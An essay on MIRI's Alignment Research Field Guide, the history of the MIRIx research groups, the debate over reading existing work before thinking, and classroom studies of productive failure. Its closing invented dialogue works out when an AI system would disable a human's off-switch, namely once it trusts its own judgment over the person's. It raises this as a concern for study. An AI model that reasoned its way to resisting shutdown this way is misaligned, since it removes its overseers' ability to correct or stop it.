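# MIRI's Alignment Research Field Guide and the MIRIx research groups

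## What the guide is and whom it was written for

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* gives advice to small groups who want to do research on AI alignment without a supervisor. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the guide in March 2019 for the members of MIRIx, a program through which it had paid the expenses of independent local groups since 2014. MIRI closed the program in 2024, but its MIRIx page still recommends the guide to anyone who wants to run a research group.

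### MIRI and alignment theory

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it spent much of its first decade on essays and public conferences, and turned to mathematical research in 2013, under its present name. Its older term for an aligned system was "Friendly AI", or FAI, which appears throughout early MIRIx documents.

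The MIRIx groups mostly worked on alignment theory, which uses mathematics and conceptual argument, with few or no experiments on existing systems. A large part of MIRI's own theory concerned embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Demski and Garrabrant (2018) gave the standard account of it in *Embedded Agency*. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* opens with a man called Alexei playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, and the game has clear input and output channels. If he had a perfect copy of the game, he could treat it as a mathematical function from sequences of button presses to scores, try different sequences, and keep the one that scores best.

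A robot working in a real building cannot stand outside it and try every input, because the computation it uses to choose an action is itself an event in the building. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add two difficulties. The robot's model of the world has to fit inside the world, so it must leave most things out. The robot also has to reason about itself as a physical object, with parts that can change and can work against one another.

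Research of this kind gets little correction from outside. *Logical induction progress in AI alignment* (Critch, 2016) presented MIRI's interest as reasoning about highly advanced systems before anyone had built them, so there were no such systems to test. Proving a theorem was also usually only part of the aim. MIRI (2018) described its goal as "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. In its example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today need not be, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts.

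Checking a proof line by line, which any competent reader can do, does not show whether its definitions capture what one wanted to know about agents. MIRI conceded that, for the time being, people had to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak demonstrations to support them. Researchers did not even agree on what the problem was. *A newcomer’s guide to the technical AI safety field* calls a field "pre-paradigmatic" when its researchers disagree about the nature of the problem as well as the proposed solutions.

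Without experiments that could fail, a group of beginners could go wrong for months before noticing. The lack of experiments also made these groups cheap to run, since they needed only a whiteboard, some papers and food.

### MIRIx

MIRI started 2014 with several open problems and "very few people available to do the work" (MIRI's *2014 review*, 2015). Its own workshops were small. MIRI (2014) listed nine participants for the workshop it held on 3–11 May 2014, all of whom had attended earlier ones. MIRIx was a way to reach people outside these workshops.

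On the program's web page, MIRI said it was funding the program to get more people exposed to AI safety problems and thinking about them, to find researchers to invite to its own workshops, and to find researchers to hire. The last two reasons are about recruiting, and MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) discusses MIRIx under that heading, while its section on producing research is about veterans and staff.

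Mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers could apply to organize a workshop, and MIRI would reimburse their expenses. A workshop could be a few friends reading MIRI papers together, scribbling on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or it could be several days of work on one problem. MIRI sometimes offered to have one of its researchers attend a group's first meeting, in person or by Skype, to give tutorials and answer questions.

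The name is slightly younger than the activity. In April 2014 some members of a Los Angeles meetup, attached to the web forum LessWrong, planned a one-day workshop modeled on MIRI's. The invitation, Garrabrant's *Southern California FAI Workshop* (2014), first went out as a "Mini-MIRI Workshop". Alex Mennen, whom MIRI later listed as the contact for the Los Angeles group, objected in the comments that the event had no affiliation with MIRI, and Garrabrant changed the title. (MIRI was paying for the food all the same.)

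Years later, a reader of the guide, Nicoara, asked whether a MIRIx chapter was something like a TEDx event. TEDx events are local and self-organized, and TED explains the x as "independently organized TED event". The person who replied said yes, and recalled starting the events with Scott Garrabrant and a few others under the name "mini miri workshops" or something like it. MIRI then asked them to drop the name, because it implied that MIRI was running the workshops, and suggested "MIRIx" instead.

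That reply is almost certainly by Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. He had posted the guide, so he was the natural person to answer questions about it, and the April 2014 entry in Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* reads "Abram and I start the first MIRIx".

By June the new name was in use. The Los Angeles group announced its next meeting as *Second MIRIxLosAngeles Meeting* and invited readers elsewhere to host their own. In *MIRI’s June 2014 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2014) offered MIRI funding to anyone with an independently organized workshop. In August MIRI (2014) counted 10 groups in 4 countries. By the following March it counted 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop. MIRI had also hired a participant, James Cook, on contract to help look after the program, and was beginning to pay especially productive members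 for part-time research.

### The guide of March 2019

MIRI had always promised organizers some tips, but the guide, which is much longer than a set of tips, came five years into the program. The early groups worked without it. Long before it appeared, the Los Angeles group had done the work that led to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

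Other posts on the same forums linked to the guide from 15 March 2019 onward. The AI Alignment Forum's *Community* page lists it under Demski's user name, but the text uses "we" throughout and is signed "The MIRI research team", so it is safest to treat it as the team's document, posted by Demski. MIRI said in its announcement that it based the advice on its own experience of what makes research groups succeed or fail. It cited no studies and did not say which groups it had in mind, though it named three that were becoming more active: a new one in Irvine, one in Seattle that was restarting, and one in Vancouver that was looking for members.

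The body of the guide has four parts:

- "You and your research" is about finding a question and working on it, alone or with others.
- "Logistics of getting started" deals with partners, schedules, rooms, food and the first large meeting.
- "Models of social dynamics" covers conversation, membership and norms. Here the "transmitter" is the person trying to convey an idea and the "receiver" is the person whose task is to draw it out.
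- "Other useful thoughts and questions" is a list of further suggestions, from keeping minutes to finding recruits.

In an epilogue, MIRI suggests that readers spend about half a minute on each of several questions, including what is missing from the guide and what sort of document they would have written. This fits the rest of the guide, since MIRI wanted people who would form their own view of the problem instead of waiting for MIRI's.

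Before any of the practical advice come two short preambles. Each contains an argument for starting a group.

### The policy argument

Under the heading "Decision Theory", MIRI tells readers that dozens or even hundreds of similar people in similar situations will also read the guide, reason in much the same way, and make matching choices. It therefore recommends that readers ask which policy would do the most good if everyone like them followed it, and then work out what that policy prescribes for someone with their particular characteristics.

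To see why the second step matters, suppose 300 people read the guide, and 40 of them have a friend nearby who knows enough mathematics and would enjoy the work. If every reader concludes that one more person makes no difference, no group starts. If all 300 try to start a group out of a sense of duty, most will have nobody to work with. A better policy is for readers to start a group if they have such a friend and free evenings, and not otherwise. This is why MIRI warns against trying to decide for everybody at once, which can push a person into the wrong choice through guilt or pressure.

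The reasoning draws on timeless decision theory and its successors, updateless and functional decision theory, which MIRI counts among its contributions. Roughly, an agent that follows these theories treats its decision as the output of a procedure that similar agents are also running, and so chooses as if for all of them. Many philosophers reject this because one person's decision to start a group in one city does not cause anyone to start one in another. MIRI also gives no evidence that its readers think as much alike as the argument requires.

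The dispute makes little practical difference. People already have ordinary reasons for or against trying a meeting or two, depending on whether they have a willing friend, some spare time and an interest in the subject. The more serious gap is that the argument takes "the most good" as an input, so readers have to know whether one more group is worth having before they can use the policy to decide whether to found one.

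MIRI returns to the idea near the end of the guide, in a more modest form that is easier to accept. Groups might want to exchange minutes or send each other visitors. MIRI observes that if you want this but never act on it, the same is probably true of many other people, so somebody should write the first email.

### The iron cube

The second preamble, "Surface Area", speaks to the missing value. MIRI asks the reader to imagine having to move a solid iron cube, one meter on a side. It weighs about 16,000 pounds. An average person can lift about 100 pounds, so a naive estimate calls for roughly 150 willing friends. But only about 10 people fit around a cube of that size. Together the ten can lift 1,000 pounds, a sixteenth of the weight, and the other 140 have nowhere to put their hands. (Iron is in fact a little heavier than this, nearer 17,000 pounds to the cubic meter, which changes nothing.)

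MIRI concludes that MIRIx chapters are among the best ways to increase the "surface area" of people working on alignment. It also concludes that it would be a bad idea to let only the ten people who happen to stand closest to the cube think about how to think about it. MIRI did not want to become the bottleneck, or to judge what kinds of thinking people should do about embedded agency and related fields.

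MIRI is right that adding people to a problem does little if they all have to work from the same few positions, and an institute with a handful of researchers offers very few. But the surface of an iron cube is fixed. More people do not enlarge it; somebody has to bring ropes or levers, or find a way to cut the cube up. MIRI treats new people as if they added surface area to the problem, and assumes that a new group will find an approach the existing researchers have not. The group might, but it might also just read the existing researchers' papers, or spend a year on an approach that leads nowhere. More people do need more places to work from, but it remains an open question whether untrained groups will find useful ones.

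MIRI's own experience gave some reason for doubt. MIRI reported in its mid-2014 plan that newcomers had found it difficult to contribute to research at its workshops. They needed better tutorials and more time with the problems before they could do much at the cutting edge, so MIRI was reserving its research workshops mostly or entirely for veterans. A defender of MIRIx can answer that this is a case for local groups, because a workshop lasts days, while a group that meets every other week for a year gives its members the time the newcomers lacked. That seems fair about time, but a group would get tutorials from MIRI only now and then.

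MIRI acknowledged in 2018 that, until recently, it had only known how to speed up its research with a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician, and that it had required its hires to fit its own research taste extremely closely. Its newer lines of work, built around software, could use good engineers from many backgrounds, but MIRI was keeping the technical details private. Outside groups were left with the older, published problems, including embedded agency, where MIRI had found it hardest to make use of extra people.

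Hiring in the first year also supports this. MIRI went from one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 to four by March 2015, adding Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Patrick LaVictoire. All three were on the list for the official May 2014 workshop as veterans of earlier workshops, so MIRI did not need MIRIx to find them. Garrabrant, however, came to MIRI from the Los Angeles group, as a contractor in 2015 and full time from that December. His is the best early case of a group finding a new research direction, though he and Demski had each been working on the group's central problem before it formed.

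## Choosing a question, and whether to read first

MIRI begins the practical part of the guide with a worry it sometimes heard, that nobody can expect to do research in an afternoon if even a summer internship feels too short for real progress. It answers that people who cannot make progress in five minutes cannot make any in a million years either. MIRI calls this reasoning "Zeno-esque", after the Greek philosopher Zeno, who argued that a runner can never finish a race because he must always cover half of the remaining distance first.

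Taken literally, this is wrong, because someone who needs two years of probability theory to understand a problem will make no progress on it in most five-minute stretches of those years. But MIRI is really objecting to the habit of treating research as two stages, in which people learn what others have found and only then try to add to it. There is always more to learn, and beginners cannot judge in advance how much of it they need, so they may never reach the second stage.

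MIRI instead proposes a four-step procedure that people can try alone or in a group. It adds that no procedure will suit everybody.

### The four steps

The group begins by writing a list of questions where everyone can see it. MIRI wants the list to focus on what members do not know how to do and what confuses them. The list can also include half-formed ideas that someone wants to develop or hear criticized.

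The members then pick the question that interests them most. A group of more than three can split up to discuss different questions or the same one, and agree on a time to come back together. The list stays up so that people who run out of things to say can move on to another question.

Next they clarify what they want to know and what they think might be possible. In a group, the person who proposed the question usually explains it (MIRI has separate advice on how a "receiver" should draw the explanation out). Someone working alone can write down everything they think they know and everything they think they don't, without worrying yet about whether the claims are true or the questions meaningful. They then go back and try to turn each line into something that is definitely true or definitely false.

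After that they keep clarifying by stating sub-questions and making claims, informally at first and then more rigorously, and by looking for the simplest cases that still confuse them. MIRI tells them to notice when their curiosity fades and to avoid "dutiful completeness", so they don't have to finish a line of thought just because they started it. If they reach an interesting mathematical result, or even a precise mathematical question, they should write it up properly, because this often improves their own understanding and also informs others.

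The most important requirement here is that claims be definitely true or false. Three people can agree for an hour that "an agent can never fully understand itself" without noticing that each of them means something different. A precise claim can turn out to be false, and in a field with hardly any experiments, a group has few other ways to find out that it was mistaken.

### An illustration: a program that defies its own prediction

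MIRI gives no worked example, so this one is only an illustration. Suppose three people meet, and one of them writes a question from embedded agency on the whiteboard, "Can an agent predict what it will do?" That person is bothered that an agent might look at its own prediction and do the opposite.

The simplest case that keeps this difficulty is a program that predicts whether it will print 0 or 1 and then prints the other digit. The group can now make a claim that is definitely true or false, which is that the program can make a prediction that it will fulfill. The claim is false, because the program prints 1 if it predicts 0 and prints 0 if it predicts 1. A faster computer or a better method of prediction would not change this.

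Somebody then asks why the prediction has to be definite. Let *p* be the probability the program assigns to printing 1, and let *f(p)* be the probability that it prints 1 after making that prediction. A prediction is consistent when *f(p) = p*. Doing the opposite now means printing 1 if *p* is below 1/2 and 0 if *p* is above 1/2. The group must also decide what the program does when *p* is exactly 1/2, since neither digit is then the opposite of the prediction. Suppose they let it toss a fair coin.

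| Predicted probability of printing 1 | What the program does | Actual probability of printing 1 | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Prints 1 | 1 | No |
| Exactly 1/2 | Tosses a fair coin | 1/2 | Yes |
| Above 1/2 | Prints 0 | 0 | No |

So 1/2 is the only consistent prediction. The coin is necessary because if the program had to print a fixed digit after predicting 1/2, *f(1/2)* would be 0 or 1, and no prediction would be consistent.

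The group might now get sidetracked by asking why the coin helps. If they draw the graph of *f*, it runs along the top until *p* reaches 1/2 and then drops straight to the bottom. It jumps over the diagonal line *f(p) = p*, which is why there was no consistent prediction without the coin. The coin puts a single point in the gap. The group could then ask, as a question in ordinary mathematics, whether the graph must meet the diagonal if *f* has no jumps. It must, because *f(p) − p* is zero or more when *p = 0* and zero or less when *p = 1*, so if *f* is continuous the difference must be zero for some *p*. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. However strongly the program works against the prediction, then, a consistent prediction exists as long as the program's chance of printing 1 falls without jumps as *p* rises.

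By the end of the afternoon, they have turned the line on the whiteboard into several questions. One is whether a consistent prediction exists, which they have answered for this case. Another is whether the program could find such a prediction itself. It cannot simply run a copy of itself, because the copy would run another copy, and so on forever. They might also ask whether the prediction is useful, since 1/2 does not help with guessing the next digit.

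The group has not discovered anything new. The contrary program closely resembles the one in the usual proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, a result Alan Turing published in 1936. Game theorists have also long known that players may have to act at random for their predictions of one another to be consistent. Whether the group wasted its afternoon depends on what it was trying to achieve.

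### Answers to intimidation

MIRI wrote the procedure for people who do not feel entitled to try. It thinks beginners either hesitate endlessly or rely too heavily on existing authorities, and it recommends "throwing out the whole question of authority". It advises members to ask what they themselves would need to know how to do to solve the problem, rather than whether they are qualified to have an opinion about it.

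This is hard when someone's mind goes blank. MIRI suggests that anyone with no questions declare that they must already have the full solution, then try to explain it in detail. They soon get stuck. For example, a member might begin, "We build a system that does what its users want." A friend asks how the system finds out what they want, and the member answers, "It watches what they do." But people often do things they regret, so the system has to tell a preference from a mistake, and the member doesn't know how it would. The member now has a specific question to add to the list, and didn't need anyone's permission to find it.

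MIRI similarly advises people who are sure that their first five ideas will be wrong to write them down anyway and try to make them work, so that they can see what goes wrong. If the problem is too large, they should shrink it to the smallest case they still do not understand. They should also let themselves get "nerd-sniped", or absorbed by a puzzle, even when the mathematics seems irrelevant. It may become relevant later, and MIRI says that they are building their ability in any case.

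All of this makes research feel possible partly by changing the measure of success. MIRI concedes that meaningful progress seems very difficult to people who judge themselves by objective external metrics, and says it is much easier when they follow their own taste. It describes "optimize for your own understanding" as a mindset with a faster feedback loop. This is true in the sense that someone can find out within minutes whether they can complete a proof. But people often feel they have understood something when they have not, and the formal claims only partly protect them from this. A correct proof about the contrary program would not show whether that program resembles any AI system worth worrying about.

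MIRI's evidence for the method is that much of its own progress happens in a similar way. But MIRI had hired people who shared its research taste, so their interests led them to questions MIRI already thought important. A group of strangers might have different interests.

A commenter on MIRI's post who ran an AI safety meetup in Paris described an experience that supports the method but also shows a drawback. In January 2019, before MIRI published the guide, the organizer held a session on a paper about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The guests included a doctoral student in economics, someone with a computer science PhD and a teenager who had competed in international programming olympiads. They knew the term from blogs and podcasts, but none could describe the basic structure of such a problem. Partway through a monologue, the organizer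 gave up and asked the guests what they would do if they were the only alignment researcher left on Earth and could not recruit anyone else. The teenager took the marker and began writing down probabilities. The organizer called the discussion the most interesting of 2019.

The question got everyone thinking, which the paper had not done. But it replaced a technical subject with one that needed no technical knowledge, so the guests presumably learned little about reinforcement learning. A group could enjoy a whole year of such evenings and still learn little about the technical subjects it meant to study.

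### Is interest a good guide?

A group that chooses by interest will find a question it enjoys, but the answer may not help anyone align an AI system. The group can follow all four steps without ever discussing whether it would.

A full-time alignment researcher who reviewed the guide in the comments made this objection. The reviewer thought MIRI's advice was right for the many people who feel obliged to understand everything before they toy with a question, but pushed back "just a little" on following one's curiosity, because there are ways to check how promising an idea is for alignment.

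*How to succeed as an early stage researcher*, which draws on its author's time at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, offers one such check. It warns that beginners often have ideas only loosely connected to an important topic, so nobody would really care about the answer, and it recommends imagining the best case. The group with the contrary program could do this in a few minutes. If everything went well, they would know when an agent can hold consistent beliefs about its own choices, which would matter to anyone designing an agent that plans around its future behavior. If they had spent the afternoon on fixed points in twelve dimensions, they might have struggled to say who would use the result.

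The same piece also contradicts MIRI almost point by point. It tells newcomers to work within an established paradigm, extend a line of inquiry that others have begun, and get absorbed in their own ideas only as they gain experience. It argues that a beginner who looks for something everyone has missed probably knows too little to find it.

This advice is sensible when a field has a paradigm and senior people are around to teach it. The author had picked up a sense of what mattered from senior colleagues at the institute, but members of a MIRIx group meeting at someone's home could not do this. Alignment theory also had no paradigm yet, and *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* tells independent researchers to expect no standard template and to work out their own research agenda.

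For the sake of the field as a whole, MIRI also wants "explorers, not exploiters", rather than a hundred bright people asking the same questions and making the same assumptions. Even if each newcomer would do better by extending someone else's work, the field might do worse if all of them did so. This argument holds only if people who think for themselves come up with different ideas, and beginners may not. On their own, many are likely to have the same obvious first idea and miss the same flaw in it. A group that checks what others have tried may therefore explore more than one that does not.

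How much time a group can reasonably spend on irrelevant mathematics also depends on how long the group will last. Somebody who will do research for ten years can use one of them to become a better mathematician, but a group that dissolves after six meetings will never use the ability it was building. It should therefore ask early on who would care about the answer to its question.

### Think first or read first?

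MIRI rejects "study, then contribute," but its position on reading is moderate. It says that there is nothing inherently wrong with reading papers, even just for a broad overview, and suggests that a group might ask newcomers to read a particular one. It recommends that fewer than half of a group's meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, center on reading or discussing existing material. Members can still read as much as they like at home. MIRI does not explain how it arrived at these fractions.

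In December 2019 the writer Kaj Sotala asked on LessWrong when it is good advice to ignore existing research. He quoted the guide and the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who had described thinking about a problem alone and ignoring others' ideas about it because he expected existing work to be confused and unhelpful. Sotala noted that nobody gives this advice in physics, where people who try to invent the subject without studying it become cranks. He wrote that in most fields amateurs find some wrong assumption intuitive, and probably won't work out for themselves why it is wrong. He did not think the age of a field could settle when the advice applies. Philosophy is very old, yet it seems reasonable to think for oneself there at least sometimes, and even established fields have open questions on which a fresh start might help.

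Rohin Shah, whose weekly Alignment Newsletter summarized new research in the field, replied that he disagreed with the recommendation in almost all cases, including alignment. He agreed with MIRI that people shouldn't put off thinking about AI safety until they had learned linear algebra, probability theory, computational complexity and machine learning, a mistake he often saw people planning to make. But while MIRI would have people return to the papers as often as their questions require, Shah thought they should have a question almost immediately and look for existing research on it as one of their first moves, since other people have already done a great deal of work they can use.

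Shah accepted that reading has drawbacks. People who work something out from first principles try many approaches that fail, and they learn from the failures why things are as they are. People who read the answer first cannot learn this way later. He still thought that working things out from first principles was almost never worth the time. Readers might also accept a bad technique because they miss flaws they would have found by building it themselves. His remedy for this was to get better at finding and questioning the assumptions in an argument.

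In a postscript, Shah added that someone whose goal was to understand a subject as fully as possible should never read the existing research. He was assuming that people have a further reason to care about the subject and will give up some understanding to reach that goal much sooner. This assumption is close to the center of the disagreement, because MIRI tells beginners to optimize for their own understanding. Ten minutes with a textbook would have served the three people with the contrary program better than an afternoon if they wanted the answer, but it would have taken away the exercise if they wanted to learn to find the mathematics in a vague worry. MIRI ultimately wants the problem solved, as Shah does, but it puts developing members' ability first.

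Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, proposed a rule that takes something from each of them. Under it, people first think about a problem themselves, then read everything others have done on it, and then combine the two. She made exceptions. Thinking alone is of little use to people who do not understand how the problem is formulated or why anyone would ask it, or who lack the data they would need. They can skip the reading if they have solved the problem by some clear standard, such as a proof or working code, though people who believe they have easily proved something that experts consider hard should be suspicious. On a famous problem, where many talented people have worked for years, it makes sense to think just long enough to see why it is hard, but on an obscure one it is reasonable to go on until you are stuck and do not expect to get unstuck soon. Kosoy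 also recommended asking afterwards what the other researchers had understood, and how one could learn to see such things for oneself.

Another contributor, John Wentworth, gave an example from his first year at college, when he spent a month of winter break looking for a fast method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can ever come out true. He knew that 3-SAT is "NP-complete", which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems. Nobody has ever found one, and he didn't either. But when he later studied the theory properly, he kept recognizing clever uses of things he had already played with, and he considered that month the most valuable time, hour for hour, that he had spent on understanding the subject. His case supports Kosoy's rule better than it supports ignoring the literature, since the month's work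 became useful when he read the proofs.

One person said that the physicist Richard Feynman advised students to derive physics from scratch. Another replied that his advice was to learn a topic, put the book away, and then see whether you can derive it, which tests your grasp of what you have read.

Jan Kulveit, who had studied theoretical physics, agreed with Kosoy. At school he had taken some pride in deriving formulas instead of remembering them, but this somewhat backfired because it didn't work for physics since about 1940. He thought that people in the rationality and AI safety communities sometimes skipped the reading or gave up when it was hard, while others read the literature but failed to connect it properly with their own ideas. He thought this led to a strange and insular culture that could put off outside experts, with people taking partial credit for discoveries outsiders already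 knew about.

A MIRIx group was especially exposed to this, because its members mostly talked to one another. Outside experts might have told them that their result was old, but such habits would drive those experts away. MIRI's limit on reading in meetings does not cause the problem by itself, but a group that also reads nothing between meetings will soon run into it. Someone could guard against it by searching for earlier work before the group writes anything up, when the members know exactly what to search for.

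*In defence of ignorant thinking* makes the best case for delaying the reading, without assuming that newcomers are talented. It grants that a newcomer's approach probably won't be any good. But nobody yet fully understands how to conceptualize topics in general or which questions to ask about them, so it helps if some people think before they learn how everyone else does it. This is an argument for a few people doing so, and most of them will gain little.

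### Evidence from classrooms

Nobody in this dispute cited a controlled comparison. Education researchers have made many on the related question of whether students learn a new idea better if they attempt problems about it before or after a teacher explains it. Those who favor explaining it first argue that beginners otherwise waste their limited working memory searching blindly for a solution. The main rival method is "productive failure", which Manu Kapur developed. Students attempt a problem that needs a concept they have not learned, and usually fail to find the standard solution. A teacher then uses their attempts to explain the concept.

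In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur, both at ETH Zurich, published a meta-analysis of 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Each comparison was between students who tried problems before instruction and students who had the instruction first. The groups that tried problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) on tests of conceptual understanding and of the ability to apply it in new situations. An average student in those groups scored about as well as a student at the 64th percentile of the others. The groups showed no detectable difference in carrying out procedures (−0.03, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.15).

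When Sinha and Kapur corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, their estimate of the effect rose from 0.36 to 0.87. It is odd for such a correction to more than double an effect, and their method uses only the statistically significant results, so 0.36 is the safer number. They found the studies by searching for articles that cited Kapur's own papers, so they may have missed work by people outside that line of research. However, about half of the comparisons came from randomized experiments, and the effect did not differ significantly between these and the less controlled classroom studies.

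The order matters because students who already know the procedure often solve problems mechanically, without attending much to their structure. *Problem solving before instruction (PS‐I) to promote learning and motivation*, the protocol for a systematic review of the same question, makes this point. Sinha and Kapur observed it in some of the studies they pooled, where students who got the exploratory problem after the lesson just applied the formula they had learned. This is close to MIRI's complaint about people who absorb information without a question in mind.

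ETH Zurich's own account of the work, *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), also describes a university course in which students could attempt problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60% did so. Historically, 55% of students had passed the course, and the success rate was 20 percent higher among those who did the extra problems. This is weak evidence, because students who volunteer for extra work would probably have done better than average anyway.

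Later results are more mixed. Loibl and Rummel (2014), in *Knowing what you don't know makes failure productive*, had found an advantage both for trying problems first and for instruction that builds on students' typical solutions. Loibl and Leuders tested the same ideas in 2024 on Bayesian reasoning (updating a probability on new evidence) and found neither effect. Loibl worked on both studies, so it is hard to blame the 2024 result on researchers misunderstanding the method. *When Failure Prevails*, a conference poster from April 2026, reports a simulated lesson on standard deviation in which exploring before or after instruction produced equal scores on the concepts taught. Those who explored first did better on questions that required further inference.

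There is also a very small trial with beginners in programming, *Investigating the Use of Productive Failure as a Design Paradigm* (2024). Both methods worked well at the time. Two weeks later, three of the nine students who had started with instruction could not reproduce the expected solution, while everyone in the other group still could. Two of those three had solved the task before, so the difference reflects only two people forgetting the solution.

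Some students also gain more than others. Sinha and Kapur found no advantage to trying the problem first for children in the second to fifth grades. The results for that group slightly favored instruction first, and they suggested that children that young may lack the relevant knowledge to draw on. *Prior math achievement and inventive production predict learning from productive failure* found that both factors predict how much students learn from trying a problem before instruction. MIRIx members were adults, often with a good deal of mathematics, so in this respect they were suited to trying the problem first.

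For a research group, the larger difficulty is that all these students were learning something their teachers already knew. Both groups in each comparison received the instruction, so the studies cannot show what happens to people who attempt a problem and never look up the answer. Most of the interventions also lasted between a few hours and a few days. At most, the studies support Kosoy in the 2019 dispute, and only for a fairly short attempt followed by serious reading. They can't be used to decide whether a group should spend a month on first principles, the time commitment that worried Shah.

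Two of the detailed results matter for groups without a supervisor. The benefits were larger overall when students worked together during the attempt, which is encouraging for MIRIx. They were also larger when the instruction built on the students' own solutions, but a group that reads a paper after its attempt has to work out for itself how the paper relates to its mistakes.

The other result is that for general skills, such as designing a fair experiment, the studies slightly favored instruction first. One explanation Sinha and Kapur discuss is that students practicing such a skill may not find out that their approach has failed, so they have no clear gap in their knowledge for the later lesson to fill. Choosing a good research question is a skill of this kind, and a group can be bad at it for a long time without realizing it. Occasional criticism from an experienced researcher would probably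 help more than extra reading or free exploration.

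## How a research conversation should go

A group without a supervisor has to get most of its criticism from its own members, but criticism can come too early, before the person with the idea has worked out what it is. In the guide's section on social dynamics, MIRI gives people roles in a conversation and explains when they should start criticizing the idea. MIRI calls the models in this section "half-baked" and asks readers to treat them as true in spirit but false in detail.

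### Two people at a time

MIRI reports that its research conversations tend to go better when they are mainly between two people. Others can be present, but in any five minutes two people, the transmitter and the receiver, should do most of the talking. The transmitter might want to convey a confusion, a chain of reasoning, or some background the conversation needs. The transmitter speaks for the receiver's benefit and does not try to make sure everyone else is following, because MIRI thinks a discussion that four or five people can all follow is usually worse overall.

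The others watch both speakers and try to notice where the two are talking past each other, or where both agree that something makes sense although neither understands it. MIRI suggests that the audience speak up from time to time, probably with less than 10% of the words together. An interjection can change the roles, so that an audience member becomes the transmitter or receiver and one of the two speakers drops out.

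The full-time researcher who reviewed the guide thought this model was the most useful part for someone already doing alignment research. The reviewer had probably used it intuitively for years, but found that an explicit version helped them work out why a conversation was going badly. The organizer of the Paris meetup remembered seeing Demski act as the receiver at a summer school, drawing out a man called Vlad on optimizers.

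### What the receiver does

The receiver's simplest task is to repeat what the transmitter said in different words, so that the transmitter can tell which parts the receiver understood. The receiver can also write the idea on a whiteboard, as formally as possible, and have the transmitter correct it. MIRI recommends using type theory, a branch of logic in which every object has a declared kind, and thinks just writing down the kinds is very helpful. For example, if the transmitter says an agent "trusts its successor", the receiver can ask whether trust connects two agents or an agent and one particular claim that its successor makes.

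Receivers are often tempted to round an idea off to something they already understand. To guard against this, MIRI recommends finding at least two interpretations and asking a question that distinguishes them. This takes more effort than asking "what do you mean?" because the second interpretation has to be one that the transmitter might really hold.

The receiver also looks for implications of the transmitter's idea. If the idea would solve some other problem, pointing this out shows that the receiver sees why it would be exciting. If the implication is not what the transmitter had in mind, it reveals a misunderstanding. If it is absurd, the two may have made a mistake earlier and can go back to look for it.

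Until the speaker has fully expressed the idea, the receiver assumes it contains something interesting, even if the stated version has a fatal flaw. MIRI compares the job to a midwife's. The receiver should speak up when something makes no sense, but should wait for a firm proposal before looking for ways to make it fail.

When nobody has an idea to convey, the receiver can play what MIRI calls a mischievous Socrates, who asks about things everyone considers basic or defends an absurd position. This person can look like a transmitter but is a receiver, because the purpose is to draw ideas out of the others.

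Transmitters may make claims that MIRI calls "totally fake", provided they stay in touch with the intuition behind them. Someone with a half-formed idea usually has an intuition but can't yet express it well. If they have to defend their wording, they will probably drop the idea or retreat to something they already knew how to say. MIRI suggests that they announce every so often that what they're about to say is totally wrong, so that the receiver knows not to bother refuting it.

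The transmitter may also decline to answer a question they don't want to think about. This permission is easy to abuse, because the unwelcome questions may be the ones that would expose a flaw in the idea. The others are supposed to attack the idea later, once it is clear enough, but somebody has to decide when that is, and the transmitter may prefer never to reach that point. The group could settle this with a test from the guide's own research procedure, and begin the attack once a claim on the whiteboard is definitely either true or false.

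### An invented conversation

Suppose Maya, Tom and Ines are discussing how to make sure people can switch off an AI system. A system pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent this, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. "Everything I'm about to say is wrong," Maya begins, "but I think it would be fine if the AI just didn't know what we wanted."

Tom restates the idea instead of objecting that a system with no idea what people want would be useless. "So a system that's less sure of its goal puts up less of a fight when we reach for the switch?" he asks. Maya says this is close but makes the system sound timid.

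Tom can now think of two things Maya might mean. An uncertain system might be cautious and do less of everything, or it might treat someone reaching for the switch as information about what people want. "Say it's working overnight and there's nobody in the building," he says. "Is it still safer than one that's sure of its goal?" If she means caution, she should say yes. She thinks about it and says no. "It needs somebody there, because the person knows something it doesn't."

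Tom goes to the whiteboard. He supposes that the system wants whatever is best for the person, and that it has a plan worth 10 to the person if the plan is good and −10 if the plan is bad. He also supposes that the system is 60% sure the plan is good. If the system goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch to a person who can tell good plans from bad ones, the person will stop a bad plan, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. "Then it wants us to have the switch," he says. Maya says this is what she had been trying to say.

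Tom raises objections only now. He asks, "What if it's 99% sure? And what if the person gets it wrong one time in ten?" They work out the other cases.

| What the system does | Expected value if it is 60% sure | Expected value if it is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead regardless | 2 | 9.8 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the switch to a person who is always right | 6 | 9.9 |
| Leaves the switch to a person who is wrong one time in ten | 5 | 8.9 |

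When the person can make mistakes, the confident system expects to do better by disabling the switch. Ines, who has hardly spoken, has been working out where the change happens. "It's at 90%," she says. "The system disables the switch once it's more confident in its own judgment than in the person's. That might be all right if its confidence is justified, but I'm worried about a system whose confidence isn't."

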